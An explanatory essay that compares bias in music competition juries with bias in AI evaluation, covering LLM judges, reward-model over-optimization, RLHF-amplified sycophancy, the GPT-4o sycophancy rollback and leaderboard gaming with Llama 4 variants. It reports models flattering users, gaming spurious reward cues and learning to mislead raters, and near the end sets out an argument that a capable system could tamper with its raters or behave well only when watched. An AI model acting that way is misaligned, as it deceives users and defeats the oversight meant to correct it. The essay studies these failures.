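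Hatto also wasn't famous, so her name didn't carry the prestige of a label like "world-renowned professional". The critics knew a moving story about an elderly woman recording at home during a long illness, which may have made them more generous, but we can't tell how much from the reviews alone.

### Favoritism in competition juries

Records of real competitions can show whether some groups of musicians do better than others, but finding out why is harder. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023), a University of Southern Denmark working paper, compares the jury and audience prizes that many competitions award. Its data cover 2,007 finalists in 370 competitions held between 1979 and 2021. The jury and the audience chose the same winner 38 percent of the time.

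They tested whether juries were biased by a finalist's sex, and whether they were biased for or against musicians from the host country. They also tested whether juries favored finalists who shared a nationality or language with jurors, or who came from neighboring countries. They did not test whether a finalist's reputation helped, or whether jurors favored their own pupils.

Musicians from the host country were about 8 percentage points less likely to win first prize than other finalists, and women were about 4 points less likely to win than men. Both differences are considerable, since the average finalist had an 18 percent chance of winning. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for earlier competition results and differences between competitions. Neither group was significantly less likely to win the audience prize.

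The researchers found almost no sign that juries favored musicians with national or linguistic ties to them. These ties were rarely statistically significant, and when they were, musicians who had them were less likely to win. Having at least one woman on the jury partly offset the disadvantage for women, but a larger share of women or a woman as jury president did not help further.

A lower chance of winning doesn't prove bias. Traveling to a competition abroad costs money, so only the strongest foreign musicians may go, while weaker local musicians may enter because it is easy. Asmat and colleagues reply that the early rounds should eliminate weaker players. But those rounds remove only players below the standard for the final, so the remaining local musicians could still be slightly weaker on average.

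Asmat and colleagues also argue from later success. Winners of an audience prize were 4.5 to 6.5 points more likely than other finalists to win a later competition, whereas a jury's first prize did not predict later wins. If juries had marked local musicians and women down for weaker playing, one would expect the juries' winners to do better afterwards. However, a musician who wins a major first prize can start a concert career and has less reason to keep competing, so the first-prize winners who do return may be those whose careers went less well. The researchers can't rule this out because they know who reached later finals but not who entered.

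Judges in some sports favor their compatriots. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analyzed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which judges rate each run from 0 to 100. Through 2018, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other judges did, by an average of 0.43 points in men's events and 0.58 in women's.

Freeski's governing body then began to drop the highest and lowest scores for each run and publicly mark them as deleted. The gap changed to −0.10 points for men and 0.21 for women. Krumer and colleagues conclude that the rule made judges themselves score more fairly. The panels also grew from five judges to six or seven, and many of the judges were new, but the analysis accounts for differences between individual judges.

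The contrast between skiing and music may come from differences in the data. Krumer and colleagues could see every judge's score, while Asmat and colleagues had only the jury's final ranking. On a panel of five, half a point of favoritism from one judge raises the average by a tenth of a point. A similar bias in music could decide a very close final without leaving a visible pattern in a list of winners.

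### Jurors and their own pupils

Famous teachers often sit on piano juries and also attract gifted students. After the 2021 Chopin Competition, the music magazine Pizzicato complained that prizewinners had studied with jurors. It named four pianists, including the first-prize winner, Bruce Liu, a student of the juror Dang Thai Son.

The overlap between prizewinners and jurors' pupils could reflect favoritism, but it would also occur if every juror were fair, because the best teachers would have the best students. Counting prizewinners can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare a juror's mark for a former pupil with other jurors' marks for the same performance, the way Krumer and colleagues compared ski judges.

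The 2025 Chopin Competition barred jurors from marking anyone they had taught in the previous four years, or anyone with whom they had another relationship that could affect their judgment. The published tables show an "s" in place of each missing mark. The rule removes the teacher's own mark but not any goodwill that other jurors feel toward a colleague's student, and it lets a juror mark someone they taught five years earlier. Asmat and colleagues note that even a juror who abstains could influence the others where the rules let jurors talk to each other.

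### AI models described as better or worse than they are

With AI, researchers can change the description and the real quality independently. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 US crowdworkers and had each one work with a weak, middling or strong model from either the GPT or Claude family. The GPT models ranged from GPT-3.5, the weakest, to GPT-5, the strongest.

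Before starting, each participant saw a page that introduced a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the participant's actual model in a third of the cases, a stronger one in another third and a weaker one in the rest. Participants then rated the model they expected to use:

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
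|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: trying to reproduce a picture with an image generator, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. When they rated the model again, people who had seen a flattering description lowered their ratings and those who had seen an unflattering one raised them. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close.

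The remaining gap is more striking than it first appears, because the people given flattering descriptions tended to have worse models. A description can be too flattering only if the family includes a better model, so two-thirds of these people had the weakest model, while two-thirds of those given unflattering descriptions had the strongest. The second group should have given higher ratings based on experience, but the first group's ratings remained higher.

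GPT-5 graded each finished product without regard to the description. Each step up in the model's true level improved the work by 0.44 standard deviations. A more flattering description was associated with an improvement of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the description could have had a modest effect on quality.

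Descriptions did change how people worked. On the last task, people given flattering descriptions sent more messages, mostly short instructions. Those given unflattering descriptions wrote longer messages, collaborated more and handed in work further from the model's wording. This task depended most on the user's creativity, but everyone also did it last, so the effect may have grown with time, whatever the task.

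Morabito and colleagues also found that participants' ratings became more favorable if the model had met or exceeded their expectations and if they had grown more confident in working with it. The quality of their finished work predicted almost none of the change in ratings, perhaps partly because quality was hard to measure. GPT-5's grades correlated with human grades at only about 0.30, and human graders agreed with each other no better. Random errors in the grades would make any real link with people's ratings look weaker.

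Based on these results, Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures expectations at least as much as it measures the models. This claim goes beyond what they tested, because their participants rated one model whose name they had seen, whereas arena voters compare answers from two unnamed models. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings in a company's own chat app, where users can see which model they are using.

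### Source labels and LLM judges

LLM judges also respond to names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts of about 200 words on ten titles. The three models then judged the posts without names, with the correct names and with two sets of false names.

All three judges tended to favor posts labeled "Claude" and mark down those labeled "Gemini". Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7 percent of the time when they had no names, 60 percent when they had the correct names, and 18.5 percent when they were labeled "Gemini". The labels changed the choice of best post by up to 50 percentage points, but changed separate scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12 points.

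Saraf and colleagues read the posts and found them hard to rank, so many of these choices may have been close enough for a slight preference for a name to decide them.

The exact numbers should be read with caution because the experiment used only 30 posts and some figures conflict. In one place, Saraf and colleagues report that Gemini chose its own unnamed posts 45.3 percent of the time, but in another they report 12 percent. Each set of false names also changed all three names at once. Any votes "Claude" gains must come from the other names, so it is hard to tell a bonus for one name from a penalty for another.

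A much larger study by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) tested how a text's supposed author affects judgments of it. According to the University of Zurich news release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, four language models wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy. The models then made 192,000 assessments of how far they agreed with the statements. When no source was named, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time.

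When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less. DeepSeek's Chinese model did too, and its agreement fell by as much as 75 percent on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most models also agreed slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to another AI.

These results show that high agreement among judges can depend on what the judges know. A developer who tests LLM judges on anonymous texts and then uses them on texts with named authors could greatly overestimate how consistent the judges are. The results don't directly measure bias in ranking AI models, because agreeing with a political statement is different from judging that an answer is well written.

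### When a track record is evidence

It can be sensible to take a label into account. Anglada-Tort, Masters and colleagues (2022), in *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, class the effect of a performer's prestige as a framing effect. That term usually means that people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, but a prestige label adds a new fact, which would be useful if it were true. Professionals usually play better than students, and the listeners had no reason to suspect a lie.

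Statistics offers a standard way to combine a track record with a fresh impression:

estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Here the spread is how much performances by the same kind of musician vary in quality, and the error is how far a listener's impression tends to be from the true quality. When the impression is unreliable, w is small and the expectation gets more weight.

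Suppose that professionals average 80 points and students 70, with a spread of 5 points in each group. A listener hears a short excerpt and thinks it deserves 76. If the listener's error is also 5 points, w is one half. After a full recital, the error might fall to 2 points, which raises w to 0.86:

| Label | Expectation | Impression | Estimate after an excerpt | Estimate after a recital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
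| Professional | 80 | 76 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Student | 70 | 76 | 73.0 | 75.2 |

A careful listener would therefore rate the same excerpt 5 points higher with the "professional" label, but the same recital only 1.4 points higher. The narrowing gap in Morabito and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. It doesn't prove that participants weighed the evidence well, because the gap could also narrow if they revised their opinions too little.

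The quality of an AI answer is often hard to judge. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be unable to check the reply, so it makes sense to consider a model's record on medical questions when deciding whether to believe it. But a rater's job is to compare two specific answers, and if the rater chooses one because it comes from a more famous company, the developer learns nothing new about the answers.

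When many judges each adjust their marks for reputation, the average gives reputation too much weight, even if each adjustment is reasonable by itself. Suppose 17 jurors with independent errors hear the excerpt in the example. Their average impression is much more reliable than a single juror's, so the expectation should receive a weight of only 1/18, and the "professional" label should add about 0.6 points. But if each juror has already adjusted their own mark, the label still adds the full 5 points to the average.

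Competitions can make this mistake with their own earlier rounds. In Warsaw, marks from earlier rounds already count towards the final score, so a juror who gives a pianist a higher mark in the final because of a wonderful second round counts that round twice. The formula depends on each mark reflecting only the performance just heard, but jurors can't just forget what came before.

Similar double counting can occur with AI leaderboards. Morabito and colleagues took the reasoning and creativity scores on their introductory pages from LMArena rankings. If a company shows users a model's ranking and later collects their ratings, those ratings will partly repeat the votes behind the ranking. An analyst who treats the two sources as independent would be too confident in the result. Asking users what they expect of a model before they rate it, as Morabito and colleagues suggest, would help measure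 the overlap.

A reputation may also come partly from luck, as it did for pianists who drew a good performance slot in Brussels. A later jury impressed by such a pianist's prize would be rewarding the lucky draw again.

An orchestra has better reasons than a competition jury to consider a candidate's previous jobs, because they can provide evidence that a short audition can't. The orchestra can consider them separately, after the committee has judged the playing, so that they don't also raise the audition marks.

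## How training magnifies what raters reward

A language model trained with a biased reward model can repeat that bias in everything it writes, whereas a jury's bias changes one result. How common a superficial cue becomes in the model's writing depends on how heavily the reward model weights the cue and how much the answers differ in quality.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

A simple model of a learned reward is:

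r = q + g × c

Here q is an answer's quality, c is a superficial cue such as length, and g is the weight the reward model gives the cue. The simplest way to use such a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward r.

Suppose that quality and the cue are unrelated and that both follow bell curves with an average of 0. The cue has a standard deviation of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of s. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.77 on average, so the chosen answer has on average:

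quality = 1.77 × s² / √(s² + g²)

cue = 1.77 × g / √(s² + g²)

With g = 0.5, the results are:

| Standard deviation of quality | Gain in quality | Gain in the cue | Gain in quality if g were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.64 | 0.35 |

The cue has the same weight in both rows, but the bias removes about a tenth of the improvement that an unbiased reward would bring in the first row and nearly two-thirds in the second. When the 16 answers are almost equally good, they differ mainly in the cue, so the highest reward usually goes to an answer with a lot of it. Appearance decided the contest between Anna and Ben for the same reason.

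Reinforcement learning works more gradually than best-of-n sampling, but each step builds on the last. Training can therefore move the model much further from its original answers than choosing the best of 16 answers can.

### When more selection makes answers worse

In this simple model, choosing from more answers never lowers quality. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 would raise the gain in quality from 1.58 to 2.90 in the first row and from 0.13 to 0.24 in the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same pattern for independent errors, but the paper's experiment gave a different result.

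Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula:

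true quality = d × (α − β × d)

The distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model usually writes. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces the gain. Quality peaks when d equals α / (2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

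*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that helps to explain the decline. A language model can give three answers, and the reward is 60 percent quality and 40 percent a spurious score:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
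| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among typical answers this reward looks useful, because it puts A above B and C hardly ever appears. But the more answers the developer chooses from, the more likely it is that one of them is C, which then wins:

| Number of answers to choose from | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 |
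| 256 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps because it mostly picks A over B, but strong selection finds the rare answer whose reward is badly wrong. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress as selection got stronger.

The amount of selection that is safe grows slowly with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only about 40 percent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. In their theory, the furthest it is worth moving the language model from its original answers grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

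The trend held when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels. However, their labels contained no shared bias. If most raters prefer long answers, collecting more of their choices will only train the reward model to match that preference more precisely.

### Longer answers

An early demonstration that training magnifies what human raters reward involved answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used standard RLHF to train a small language model on three sets of preferences. With WebGPT, a set of human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

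The researchers then compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2 percent of the total gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on a set of conversations and 53 percent on a set of technical questions. The reward model therefore did not always depend this heavily on length.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length and targeted moderately longer answers. On WebGPT, this model beat the original model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for standard RLHF. LLM judges decided these comparisons and may have favored length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 percent of the time, even though those answers were longer on average than the length-trained model's. Training toward length must have changed something else that the judges liked.

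To remove the length bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often. The reward model stopped favoring longer answers, but its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), examined methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in these methods did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

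### Agreeing with the user

Language models sometimes agree with a user's mistaken belief, a tendency called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe early evidence from Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues then worked out when training on such a preference makes a model more sycophantic.

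In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × r), where k is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that all answers agreeing with a false belief receive the same reward, and that all answers correcting it receive a reward that is lower by a fixed gap. The odds of agreement after training are then:

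new odds = old odds × e^(k × gap)

A model that agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time before training will agree 40 percent of the time afterward if k × gap is 1, and 65 percent of the time if k × gap is 2. A model that starts at 1 percent will rise to only 2.7 percent when k × gap is 1, so training has much less effect on a model that already resists the false belief. If the gap is negative, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

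Raters can favor agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in each of nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth. On the logit scale, the nine mild preferences add up to about 3.6 and the one strong preference is about −4.6, so the reward model will favor correction on average.

To find out how often reward models favor agreement over correction, the researchers added a user's false belief to factual questions, with phrases such as "I think the answer is X". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As best-of-n sampling chose from more answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

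The gap between rewards therefore predicted which way selection would shift the model. This is fairly direct evidence for amplification, although it doesn't show how the public reward models became biased.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief may also reward an answer that repeats it. If they are right, arena votes and chat app feedback contain more of this bias than ratings from people who did not write the prompts.

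### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and withdrew it days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

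OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI combines several reward signals during training, and the GPT‑4o update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

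A small change in weights can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose that the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Total effect on a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 |

Training would make flattery rarer in the first row and more common in the second, even though the primary signal in the second row still counts against flattery and has the larger weight.

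OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

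The trial measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was partly the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model trained to win users' approval was likely to do well on it. The expert testers' doubts were more independent evidence.

This is the company's own early assessment of one incident, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and hold back models with behavior problems even when user trials look good.

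### Swapped choices and wrong labels

Developers treat a rater's choice as a record of what that person prefers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold on to their choices, using a method that psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of those choices, they saw the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to explain why they had chosen it.

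Participants failed to object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent. One participant had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The explanations suggest that people had not simply forgotten their preferences:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
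|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they chose | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that matched the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that matched the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague reasons | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations still matched the original choice. Participants could not see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Most importantly, each swap came after the choice was recorded. The experiment shows that raters' explanations are a poor check on their choices, but it doesn't show that 91 percent of choices are arbitrary or that the recorded labels are wrong.

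Replacing people with LLM judges did not solve the problem. When Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the opposite answer, nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu correctly named their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91.4 percent of the time, among the thirteen with clean data for this test.

A separate experiment examined what happens when labels really are wrong. Wu took a public set of about 160,000 human choices between AI answers, reversed some of them at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred:

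| Share of labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16.3 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time. The formula then gives A a score 1.39 higher than B's. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only 68 percent of the time in the data, and the difference in scores falls to 0.75. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair is unchanged, but quality now affects the reward much less.

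Reversing labels changed the order of the scores as well as weakening them. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, so shrinking all the scores equally would have done little harm. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the reward model's preferred response changed in about 11 percent of pairs, and with 30 percent reversed, in about 20 percent. The gain from best-of-n sampling shrank as errors increased and disappeared when half the labels were wrong, while the reward models' own scores kept rising. Ordinary accuracy would also have revealed the problem at 50 percent, but it is easier to miss at 10 or 20 percent, where accuracy hardly changes.

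Random labeling errors also made the reward models depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30 percent of them were reversed. Reversing labels at random makes it harder for the model to learn about content, though it does not itself favor long answers. Order effects that average out on a leaderboard could therefore still add to a length bias in a reward model.

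The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30 percent with the largest differences left much of it intact. Superficial cues have the most influence when scores are close, so errors in real preference data may do more damage than the same number of random errors. Wu used two fairly small reward models, the larger of which was more robust, and tested best-of-n sampling instead of full reinforcement learning. The percentages may therefore not hold for the systems companies use.

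### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

An obvious response to length bias is to subtract points for length. In May 2026, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reported that such a correction can shift the pressure of training to a different cue. The simple model of selection shows how. Take the case where answers differ little in quality, and add a second cue that also has a weight of 0.5:

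| Reward | Gain in quality | Gain in first cue | Gain in second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes both cues | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| First cue removed | 0.13 | 0 | 1.64 |

Removing the first cue leaves the second with less competition, so selection favors it more strongly. Quality still improves slightly here, because the cues are harmless and unrelated to quality. If the second cue does more harm than the first, removing the first can make answers worse overall.

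Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted points for each token in an answer. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

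Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers think that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score the less hedged answers as confident. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy without any shift to another cue.

More confidence with less accuracy is worrying because raters may not notice it. Wu cites earlier work by Wen and colleagues, who found that language models can learn to mislead people through RLHF. Raters could likewise be misled into choosing a confident wrong answer.

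Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can produce identical results on such a test, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the language model gives after training. The researchers recommend checking those answers for quality and for several cues at once, including length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough such evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

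Some cues are hard to notice in a single answer from the trained model. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. It was about seven times as common in 2026 as in 2019, and they found that both human raters and public reward models favor it. They conjecture that the phrase can make a single answer look more careful, and that its drawback appears only when a reader sees it repeatedly in a longer text. Raters who compare two answers at a time cannot detect that drawback. The researchers also expect that if only the phrase were suppressed, models would express the same contrast another way.

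### How much harm a systematic error can do

Most of this evidence concerns answers that are longer, more flattering or less accurate than they should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the same process could be fatal with a sufficiently powerful system. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, quotes the argument and examines it. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

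1. Human raters make systematic errors, which follow regular and predictable patterns.
2. The most accurate model of their ratings will therefore include those errors.
3. A system that maximizes the predicted ratings will look for situations in which people give high ratings by mistake.
4. A powerful enough system could create such situations, for example by controlling what the raters see or by taking over the process that records their ratings.

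One participant in the dialogue asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, when it might just lose some value in the places where it is wrong. Stated precisely, the argument is that if the reward is always within some amount e of an answer's true quality, the answer with the highest reward can be at most 2e worse than the best one. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.05 could lower the quality of the chosen answer by at most 0.1, however strong the optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that selection does no harm when the error is the same for every answer, since a reward model that adds 10 points to everything still ranks the answers correctly.

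The other participant accepts small errors but insists that they be small everywhere. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reward was wrong by as much as 0.28, and selection led to an answer 0.5 worse than the best. C's reward was far too high, but C appeared only 2 percent of the time, so a developer could easily have missed the error. Accuracy on typical answers is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model is accurate on the unusual answers that strong optimization finds.

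How often such answers exist is partly an empirical question. A commenter on the dialogue points out that even very strong selection can keep improving quality if the errors are unrelated to quality and extreme errors are rare enough. Another doubts that they would be unrelated, since the reward and the true goal may have little to do with each other in unfamiliar situations. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is evidence that these conditions don't always hold, even for ordinary language tasks.

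The last step of Yudkowsky's argument requires both a biased reward and a system that pursues high ratings as a goal and can interfere with the people or software that produce them. The skeptical participant expects training to penalize any such behavior that raters see. The reply is that a system that understands its own training might behave well only where bad behavior would be caught. Experiments on length or flattery can't settle this disagreement because they measure how a reward changes a model's answers, not what a more capable system would do to the people giving the ratings.

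## How developers and voters can exploit rater bias

Training can make a model's answers longer or more flattering without anyone intending it. Developers who know what voters reward can also aim for it, and people who want a particular model to win can vote for it regardless of its answers.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, but it was different from the one people could download.

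Testers soon reported that Maverick performed differently on other platforms. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. LMArena wrote in a statement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference".

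The experimental version fell from second place to fifth under style control, which corrects for length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, because the experimental version also lost places when LMArena corrected for style and sentiment together. The emojis probably contributed little, since they had almost no weight in that analysis. The two versions may also have differed in usefulness. Because many models had nearly equal scores, the gap of 30 places makes the difference look larger than it was.

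LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told The Verge that it tries many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

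Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His account supports the criticism but may therefore not be first-hand.

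LMArena promised to update its rules. The current ones, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let a developer list a model before its official release only after it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days.

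The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt when Arena tested a public model. Developers could use these standing instructions to request a particular style. The current rules no longer mention this option.

### The best of 27 variants

Tuning for votes becomes more effective when a developer can test several versions and publish only the winner. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about two million comparisons and collected a further sample from LMArena between January and March 2025. In that sample they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for questions about images. LMArena published results only for models that became public, so developers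 could keep disappointing scores private. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so luck makes some too high and others too low. If these errors follow a bell curve, the expected inflation is:

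inflation = m × standard error

Here m is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. If the standard error is 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants will appear about 20 points better than it is, on average.

More votes reduce the standard error. For a model that wins about half its comparisons against rivals with well-established scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these approximate figures on the usual Elo scale:

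| Votes per variant | Standard error, in points | Inflation for the best of 27, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 |

Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer can still exploit this luck by publishing only the higher score.

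Pianists who apply to the Queen Elisabeth Competition face a similar temptation, because jurors first select them from videos. Someone who records a piece 27 times and submits the best take may seem to play better than they usually do. The live rounds then test them again, as new votes do for a model.

### Luck and real preference

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing. In one passage they reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and in another a gain of about 100 points from ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 variants, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes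 from luck alone.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, LMArena distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 10. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the chosen variant will be about 36 points better than the average variant, and luck will add another 9 points to its score.

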